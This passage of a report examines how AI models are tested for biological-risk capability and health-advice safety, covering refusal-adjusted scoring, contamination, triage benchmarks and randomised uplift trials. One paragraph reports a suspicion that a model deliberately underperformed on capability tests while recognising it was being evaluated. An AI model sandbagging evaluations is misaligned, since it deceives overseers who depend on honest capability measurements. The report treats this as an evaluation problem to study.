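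GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the same questions and scored 63.3% without credit for refusals, 15 points below GPT-Rosalind-6's score. The two models share weights, so the gap almost certainly comes from Astra's refusals and not from a lack of knowledge. A reader who saw only Astra's 63.3% would think the model was well short of the 80% threshold.

Simple addition would overcorrect here, giving Astra 92.5% and Rosalind 87.7% and making the version that refuses more look more knowledgeable. Rosalind's raw 78.3% is a better guide to what Astra knows, because it comes from the same weights with fewer refusals. Most models have no commercially available counterpart like this, so testers need a variant with safeguards turned off to make the same comparison. OpenAI was already using such a variant with GPT-4. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes giving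 expert participants a research-only version that answered risky biology questions directly.

### Settings and effort

Even without refusals, a score depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to get a model's best performance. They choose the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and how long the model may reason before it answers. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs with roughly ten times the computing budget of the standard model, so OpenAI expected it to beat GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in some areas despite Rosalind's extra training in biology. If a developer tests a model with a smaller computing budget than customers can buy, the score will understate what the model can do for them.

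OpenAI reported GPT-Rosalind-6's scores on three research tests at the highest reasoning budget it had tried. The model scored 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0% for its predecessor. It completed 37.7% of genomic data analysis tasks at the first attempt, up from 16.7%, but OpenAI ran that test in a different setup from the one customers use. The figures are more useful as estimates of what the model can do under favourable conditions than as a description of the product.

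A single setting, such as web search, can also affect a score. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World Class Bio test from 61.6% to 59.2% to account for web search. That drop of 2.4 points is nearly as large as the three-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test. The lower score is right for comparing Astra with models that had no web search. The higher score may be more realistic for estimating how much help a person could get, because someone planning misuse would probably have web search. A report should give both scores and label them.

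Testers also can't be sure that a model is trying. Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of it. The model's scores on the tests for the High threshold fell slightly, while it showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. But a small drop could also be chance, and testers can't tell which from the scores alone. Longer reasoning and better tools don't solve this problem, because a sandbagging model won't use them to do its best.

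### Contamination and held-out questions

A model may also do well because its training data included the questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. The score then partly measures memorization. Public benchmarks are the most exposed, since developers train models on large amounts of web text and people discuss the questions online.

Testers can reduce the risk by keeping questions private, or "held out". OpenAI states that its Gryphon set has never been published and that the SecureBio virology questions it uses are fully held out. A newer approach is to use unpublished experimental results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, for which seven academics supplied 21 such results from experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model is given the background and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment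 supports the hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't have memorised them from a paper. But with only 21 results, one or two lucky predictions could noticeably change the score.

Private questions are harder for outsiders to check. When OpenAI calls the Gryphon set uncontaminated, readers have to trust that no copy leaked, that the questions are good and that the answer key is right. Anyone can inspect public questions, but any later model may have trained on them. Having an outside body hold the questions and run the test, as SecureBio does, is a reasonable compromise. It still depends on the developer not training on the questions its model receives during the test.

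### Choosing the passing score

Developers set the passing score in different ways, some easier to defend than others. In one OpenAI test, the model sees five designed proteins and must pick the one that binds to its target. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 50%. It reasons that errors compound over the many steps of a biological experiment, so a real change in what people can do is most likely once the success rate at each step is fairly high.

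The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If a project has five steps and each succeeds half the time, the project succeeds about 3% of the time. At 80% per step, that rises to 33%, and at 95%, to 77%. This explains why OpenAI wanted a high threshold, but it doesn't justify 50% in particular. The calculation also assumes that nobody repeats a failed step. A patient team that can tell when a step has failed and has the resources to repeat it could succeed with a much weaker model.

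OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with Ledidi, a free design program, on a DNA design test and set the threshold at winning 80% of the comparisons. The model fell well below that. A freely available tool makes a good baseline because an attacker could use it anyway, so only what the model adds counts as uplift. The choice of 80% is still a judgement, as it is on the biorisk knowledge test.

OpenAI also doesn't apply the thresholds mechanically. After the refusal correction, GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High level on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating, which was the cautious decision. But readers can't predict what OpenAI would decide about a borderline model unless it says how many passes are enough.

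### What benchmarks miss about laboratory work

Infobae reports that OpenAI cautions that these tests measure particular skills and do not fully assess a model's ability to cause biological harm. A troubleshooting question includes a clear description of what went wrong, but a novice at the bench may not notice the problem, may describe it badly, or may lack the manual skill to carry out the correct fix. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether the person can obtain the needed materials and equipment.

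Models that score well on benchmarks can still give bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given the novices wrong instructions. Benchmark questions have definite answers, whereas the novices had to decide what to ask and whether to believe the reply.

Liu and colleagues checked their robot task in a real laboratory, which few benchmark designers do. They gave the OpenAI model o4-mini-high the instructions from a standard commercial kit and photographs of the robot's deck. A human assistant told it where the materials were and passed on error messages until its code ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA, as sequencing confirmed. The model did better here than in the simulated version, perhaps because it didn't always check its work in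 the simulation. So a benchmark can understate practical ability as well as overstate it. But the procedure was routine, the laboratory was well equipped and a person helped, so three successes are weak evidence of how the model would do on a harder task in a makeshift laboratory.

Other testers use only simulations. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design ways to check its own results. This test covers more of a project than single questions do, but simulated cultures fail only in ways that the programmers anticipated.

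### Disclosure and rerunning the test

The STREAM checklist already covers most of what a report should disclose about a benchmark, from the exact model version to the human baseline. Reports should be especially clear about how the testers combined repeated attempts, since scoring the most frequent of 32 answers is a different measure from taking the average score of all 32. They should also be clear about how much time the human experts had and which resources they could use.

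The developer should publish separate counts of right, wrong and refused answers, both by question and by attempt, so that readers can calculate all three scores. Readers could then check the 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6 in a minute. The report should also state whether the questions were public before training ended and what the developer did to look for copies of them in the training data.

Someone with ordinary access to a model can rerun a public benchmark. They should keep the model version fixed, copy the published prompts and settings, run the whole set at least ten times, as Liu and colleagues did, and record refusals separately. They should expect small differences from the published score. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) warns that the same model can respond differently to the same risky prompts on different days, so they should also record the date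 of each run. ProtocolQA would take extra work because OpenAI rewrote the questions as short-answer questions, and an outsider without the rewritten questions and marking scheme can only approximate the test.

An outsider who tests the released model would measure it with its safeguards on. To check a claim about underlying ability, the outsider needs the developer to provide a version with the safeguards off. If the test is held out, they also need the questions from whoever owns them. SecureBio publishes current results for many models on a public dashboard. Readers who can get neither the safeguards-off version nor the questions can compare a developer's score with SecureBio's on the same test, after checking that both used the same version of the test and treated refusals the same way.

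## Tests of answers to health questions

Unlike the questions in a virology benchmark, which have an answer key, a parent's question about a child's fever may have several acceptable answers, and the best reply may be to ask about something the parent left out. Testers of health models therefore rely on physicians to define a good answer. Physicians can write a marking scheme for each conversation, or write patient cases whose correct level of urgency is known and compare the model's advice with it. They can also try to provoke dangerous answers. None of these tests involves a real patient, so testers can try situations in which a wrong answer could kill someone.

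### Marking answers against a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known test that uses marking schemes, or rubrics, consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a member of the public or a clinician. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI used AI to generate some of the conversations, took others from people who were trying to make models fail, and selected for difficulty. The model must answer the user's last message. The rubrics reward, for example, including a necessary fact or avoiding technical jargon, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

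There are 48,562 different criteria. Each is worth a number of points, depending on how important the physicians considered it, and answers lose points for harmful content. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose someone describes chest pain spreading to their arm, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining possible causes and 4 for plain language. A clear, informative reply that never mentions an ambulance scores 10 out of 20, or 50%. A badly worded reply that only tells them to call an ambulance might save their life, but it gets the same score.

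Physicians can't grade every answer from every new model, so OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer meets each criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for one physician as a grader, but the standard is not very demanding if physicians often disagree. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4.1 outscored physicians on HealthBench, so GPT-4.1 was grading its own answers in that comparison. Grading the same answers with another company's model would show whether this affected the scores.

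*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, notes that the best models' average HealthBench score doubled within a year. It also notes that the 2025 models' performance fell by a third in the worst case, and that they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which covers harder tasks, including clinicians' documentation and research.

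### Why an average can hide danger

Overall accuracy can hide missed emergencies. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 cases, 50 of them emergencies, a model gets 950 right and its developer reports 95% accuracy. But 25 of the 50 mistakes are emergencies in which the model advised the patient to wait. It missed half the emergencies, and its overall accuracy is still high because it got 97.4% of the other cases right. If an update then corrects 20 mistakes on minor complaints but causes the model to miss 10 more emergencies, accuracy rises to 96% even though missed emergencies rise from 25 to 35.

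Reporting results separately for each level of urgency solves the problem if there are enough serious cases. With only 50 emergencies, a miss rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Emergencies are uncommon among health questions, so testers have to include more of them than a random sample would contain.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where some users could connect their medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 patient scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results.

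Three physicians independently set the right level of urgency for each case, using clinical guidelines. Their agreement was very high (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Half the cases had one right level, and half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

The researchers then made 16 variations of every case by changing the patient's race and gender, adding or omitting a remark that might sway the judgement, and adding or omitting an obstacle to getting care. This gave 960 responses. The results for the cases with one right level were:

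| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | n/a | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | n/a |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in only 9.0% of the 480 responses in the table, so an average would again have hidden how often it under-triaged emergencies. The 64.8% in the top row includes anyone advised to see a doctor at all, even in a few weeks, though Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes it as people wrongly told to seek immediate care.

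The 51.6% figure represents 33 misses in 64 responses, which covered only two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, accounted for the other five. ChatGPT Health's answers identified the ketoacidosis but sometimes still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All five ketoacidosis misses came in the version of the case with laboratory results, some of which ChatGPT Health described as reassuring.

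After a reviewer objected that the test included so few emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of these to the emergency department. The miss rate across both sets is 17%, and the reviewer argued that the system looked better overall than the paper had suggested. But the combined rate depends on which emergencies the researchers chose to add. The system also failed in cases where advice matters most, such as slowly worsening asthma, because someone with that condition may well ask a chatbot, while someone having an obvious stroke is likely to get an ambulance without asking.

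Ramaswamy and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of race or gender. However, four of the five ketoacidosis misses involved Black patients, and the estimated effect of race on under-triage ranged from halving the odds to multiplying them by more than seven. The researchers ran each version of a question once, so they couldn't tell a real difference from the ordinary variation between answers to the same question.

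### OpenAI's reply and a replication

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company designed it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The researchers' prompt told the model to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask for more information. The spokesperson added that few people had access yet and that OpenAI was still working on safety before a wider release.

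Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the prompt mattered. They took one variation of each of the 60 cases and gave it to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's voice without changing any facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. On the four written cases behind the 51.6% figure, the models' under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

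| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original format | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | One letter only | 20.8% |

In the patient-voice, free-text condition, the graders classified the advice in every miss as "within 24–48 hours". The models had usually told the patient to be seen the same day, but the four-level scale has no same-day option. Many answers were also conditional, such as advice to check ketones at home and go to hospital if they were high. But requiring a letter answer doesn't always improve scores. In an earlier experiment on a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 runs when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

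Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that much of the headline rate comes from how it was measured, but their own results suggest that some of it does not. With the original prompt, the six models recommended the emergency department for the asthma patient with measurements in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. Part of that gap may come from variations that the replication didn't repeat, but ChatGPT Health also failed to recommend the emergency department in the one variation that both groups tested. A weaker model is a likely explanation, since the original study's log lists a version of GPT-5 mini. However, the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma cases clearly needed the emergency department.

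The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. It shows that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in use, but does not provide a better one.

### Red-teaming by clinicians

Rubrics and triage cases cover situations that someone thought of in advance. Clinicians who red-team a model look for others, for example by playing a patient who forgets to mention a pregnancy or insists on an unsuitable drug. Red-teaming can reveal dangerous failures but not how common they are, because the testers are deliberately trying to cause them.

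The triage study shows one way to follow up such a finding. In one case about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis message in all 16 variations when the case contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained laboratory results. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers extended the test to seven, and the message appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In another case, it appeared more often with laboratory results than without, so the results did not consistently suppress it. In two of the three highest-risk cases, it never appeared. The model's answers may still have included advice to get help, so a report should count the message and the advice separately.

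OpenAI has disclosed little about its own red-teaming of health answers. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it writes that physicians "extensively tested" the product before release, but does not say how many took part, what they tried or what they found. It also mentions red-team exercises on connected health information, but these concern privacy.

OpenAI describes its routine reviews in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). It says a network of more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties had reviewed over 700,000 example answers by June, looking for missing context, overconfidence, unclear next steps and failures to recommend care. The number of reviews doesn't show how often a physician found something dangerous.

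Neither announcement includes a scale for the severity of a failure. A sensible scale would rate the harm a patient could suffer by following the advice, from none to death, and separately how likely an ordinary user is to receive that advice. At least two clinicians should rate each failure independently, and they need a precise question. In the replication, most of the dispute was about medicine rather than how to read the model's answers. A physician re-examined 15 disputed answers and agreed every time with at least one of the two AI graders about what the model had recommended, but the physician's own view of the right advice fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six.

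### What came with the newest releases

OpenAI opened Health to US adults on 23 July 2026. Free users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users could get GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional. It had also compared GPT-5.5 Instant with physicians, who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 answers in total. OpenAI says the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the physicians' on every criterion and found that they missed fewer warning signs.

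This is stronger evidence than a rubric score alone, because physicians judged the answers and there was a human baseline. But OpenAI does not say whether the panel knew which answers came from a model, and the written announcement does not include the rate of missed emergencies. That rate matters because a model can miss fewer warning signs than physicians writing to strangers and still miss too many.

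OpenAI also monitors real conversations automatically. It reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. That figure is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because falls from 7% to 2% and from 0.07% to 0.02% are both about 71%. Even at 0.02%, there would be 200,000 flagged answers in every billion. A check for false statements can also miss an answer that is accurate but fails to tell the patient to go to hospital when necessary.

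OpenAI announced its most recent release for clinicians on 16 November in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. OpenAI says the release improves clinical answers, and it also adds agents that operate healthcare software. Grading written replies against a rubric can't show whether an agent entered the wrong dose in a patient's record, so testers also need to check what the agents do.

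### What the report should state

The report should begin with who the product is for and what it is meant to do. OpenAI states in its disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. But at the January launch, the company said it had designed the product to help decide how urgently to encourage people to see a clinician. It is therefore fair to test the product on triage, and the developer should publish a triage test of its own.

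A safety report should break down results by age group, language and other relevant patient characteristics, with the number of cases in each group. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* names children's care, medication safety and languages other than English as areas for further work. If a developer publishes only the average result from a multilingual benchmark, readers can't tell whether the model is safe in each language.

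Results by severity should include the number of emergencies, how many different conditions they covered, and how far the advice understated their urgency. The report should count omissions separately, because an answer that leaves out a drug interaction may contain no false statement. It should list the warnings that physicians considered essential and how often the model omitted each one.

A report should also describe what the model does when it lacks information. In the replication, 37% of the free-text answers to the rewritten cases included a direct question, and 60% made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. Both can be good medical practice, but a developer should test whether the model asks the right question and changes its advice after the reply. More information doesn't always help. ChatGPT Health was much less likely to send people with minor complaints to a doctor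 when it had measurements, but it also missed ketoacidosis only when it had measurements.

The product's name alone does not identify the version. In July, free and paying users of Health could get different models, and both differed from the one Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded in January. Nick Tiller, who led a separate study of chatbots' health answers, conceded to WTOP News, in *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026), that the models he had tested were out of date, but said he had not seen an audit of the current ones. OpenAI found that people with early access had more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated Health section, so a report that covered only that section would have missed most of those conversations.

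### Repeating the test on the live product

An outsider can repeat the triage test without OpenAI's help. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their cases, prompts, responses and analysis code, and five of them collected the original 960 responses by hand through the ordinary ChatGPT website in three days. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also released their rewritten cases and grading materials. The tester should start a new conversation for each case, turn off ChatGPT's memory, and record the date, the subscription plan and the model shown. Testing through a programming interface is faster, but it leaves out the product's own instructions and safeguards.

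The tester should ask each question several times, in both the original format and a patient's voice. Clinicians should grade the free-text answers without knowing which system wrote them. If AI graders grade some of the answers, a clinician should check a sample of their grades. The two AI graders in the replication disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the patient-voice cases.

Testers also need new cases, because later models may have been trained on the published ones. The new cases should cover many different emergencies, since testing 16 variations of one asthma attack provides little evidence about other conditions. If the true miss rate is around 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points requires about 140 separate emergencies.

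Answers that draw on connected medical records are harder for outside evaluators to test. Users connect their own records from US hospital systems, and an evaluator can't easily do that for a fictional patient. OpenAI could solve this by giving evaluators test accounts with invented records.

### How written cases differ from real patients

The original cases were unusually tidy. They listed symptoms in order, gave exact durations and, in half the versions, included vital signs or test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete accounts. The replication's results on this point were mixed. Across all 60 cases, the six models scored 81.8% with the original prompts. With the patient-voice versions, they scored 78.7% when answering in free text and 84.4% when answering with a letter.

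Those rewrites kept every fact from the original. A real patient may forget the most important fact, describe chest pain as indigestion, or mention a symptom only when asked. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend conversations with scripted replies, so that every model gets the same information if it asks for it. Such conversations would test whether a model asks good questions, but the test's designer would still decide what the patient knows and how clearly they explain it. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is performance in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

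## Trials with human participants

Written cases show how a model answers, but not what patients do with the answers. Researchers have to watch people use the model to learn that, and compare them with similar people working without it to learn whether it helped. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to the two groups at random, so apart from access to the AI, the groups should differ only by chance. The comparison group can usually use the internet, because patients and people planning to misuse biology already have it. The uplift, or the benefit in the case of a health assistant, is how much better the AI group does than the comparison group.

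Before the trial starts, researchers choose a primary endpoint, the one outcome they will use to judge the tool. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless tool, they would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. They also calculate the trial's power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, and recruit enough people to make that chance high. Afterwards they report a confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A finding of "no significant difference" is informative if the interval is narrow and close to no effect, but if the interval is wide, the trial hasn't settled whether the tool has a meaningful effect.

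### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. In summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running.

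The five tasks together modelled how someone might produce a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks unconnected. Participants got a goal and a well-equipped laboratory, but no protocol and no training except in safety. The staff who measured the results did not know who had used AI.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would be with the internet alone.

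The interval is wide because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them 90% power. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take roughly 250 people in each group.

The other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

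The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the primary result by coincidence.) They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

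The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as likely to succeed. It does not prove that a developer's models are safe, because it would probably have missed a real doubling of success and the participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The estimate of 1.42 does not prove danger either, because its interval is consistent with no effect and the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project.

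### Novices at a computer

Uplift was much larger when the tasks were done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from eight biology benchmarks and allowed up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some novices used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while others used the internet alone. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it. Experts without AI scored 31.0%.

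Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. This is still a large effect, and the odds ratio's interval is well above 1.

The study's weak point is its small sample. Only ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tests. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each served as their own comparison, but alternation is not random assignment. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer coding tasks, usually one task each. Some participants in both groups already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which may have made them better than the average novice at getting help from the AI.

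AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The researchers had given all participants the key paper, which they suspect removed the need for a model to find it. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret. If they are right about the paper, some of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source quickly.

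### The public and a chatbot

Health researchers have found an even larger gap between the knowledge models contain and what people get from them. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. In autumn 2024, 1,298 people in Britain read one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

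When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

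The transcripts show that participants left out information the models needed and failed to pick out the right suggestions. A relevant condition came up in only 66–73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because of these omissions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

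Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two participants given the same scenario, a brain bleed. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model told them to lie down in a dark room.

Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, cautions in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone in pain has more reason to keep asking questions and, unlike a participant reading a scenario, can check whether their neck is stiff. But fear may make them describe their symptoms less clearly, and the trial can't show which effect is larger.

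### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red alert but may overrule it.

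*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at 15 clinics in early 2025, in which a randomly chosen half of the clinicians were given an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In that group, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but this difference could easily be chance.

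The intervention in this study combined software with a good deal of human effort. In the first month, clinicians who could see the software's warnings left almost as many serious ones unresolved as clinicians for whom the software recorded warnings but did not display them. Penda then introduced coaching, peer champions and individual performance figures, and the effect grew. A clinic that installed the same software without these measures might see much less benefit.

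A second trial, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result was again not significant. The raw percentages slightly favour the comparison group but the adjusted odds ratio favours AI, so a developer who cites either figure should give both and explain the adjustment.

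The researchers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. According to the medical reference service epocrates, reviewers who did not know which group they were judging found more complete notes, more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the AI group. These better decisions may have made little difference to patients because few would have fared badly within two weeks without the tool. The trial's endpoint, treatment failure within 14 days, may also have missed some benefits. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a condition for which a child may need surgery. A missed diagnosis like that might not lead to treatment failure in that time.

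Another problem with rating notes is that a tool that comments on notes can improve them without improving the care. The trial in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), run at two Nigerian clinics, avoids much of this problem. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a model. Physicians at the clinic then examined and treated the same patients, and judged both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests for common conditions provided a further check.

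A study without a comparison group shows much less. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%. Without a comparison group, the study also can't show whether patients were better off than they would have been with an ordinary questionnaire.

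### Why trials and benchmarks disagree

Bean and colleagues checked whether benchmarks could have predicted their results. They selected 236 questions that matched the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a question set based on medical licensing exams. The models typically reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

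They also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, which would be a cheap alternative to a trial. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. More seriously, the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not the ones that were hard for people. A developer who used the scripted conversations that Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend would therefore still have to check the results against results from real users.

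Novices may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer, unlike the experts who write benchmark questions. In the laboratory trial, models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

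People can also do worse with a capable model than the model does alone. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The reverse happened on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. For work that an agent can finish by itself, the model's own score is becoming the better guide to what a user can obtain, because the user no longer has to relay each step. For lab work or a decision about a sick child, somebody still has to act on the answer, and the model's score doesn't measure how well they do that.

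### Trials and the pace of releases

Developers often object that trials cover models no longer in use. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, by which time OpenAI had phased out the version of ChatGPT they tested. An OpenAI spokesperson said that newer models were significantly better at health questions and cited internal data showing fewer errors, including in urgent situations.

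The objection is right about the numbers, and 34.5% can't be taken as the success rate of people using a current chatbot. But internal data on a model's errors don't address the trial's main finding, which is that good answers did not reach the user. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a doctor who worked on the trial replies that studies of newer systems in triage suggest the same problems remain. Those studies are also weak evidence if they are tests on written cases, such as Mount Sinai's, because such tests involve no users. Only a trial of a current model with real people would show whether the problems remain.

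The models in the Hong, Zhang, Bean and Penda trials all came out before September 2025. Some developers have studied people using newer models, but these studies are smaller and may measure something else. For instance, Anthropic's five-team exercise with Mythos 5.1 compared teams with and without plant-disease experts, not teams with and without the model.

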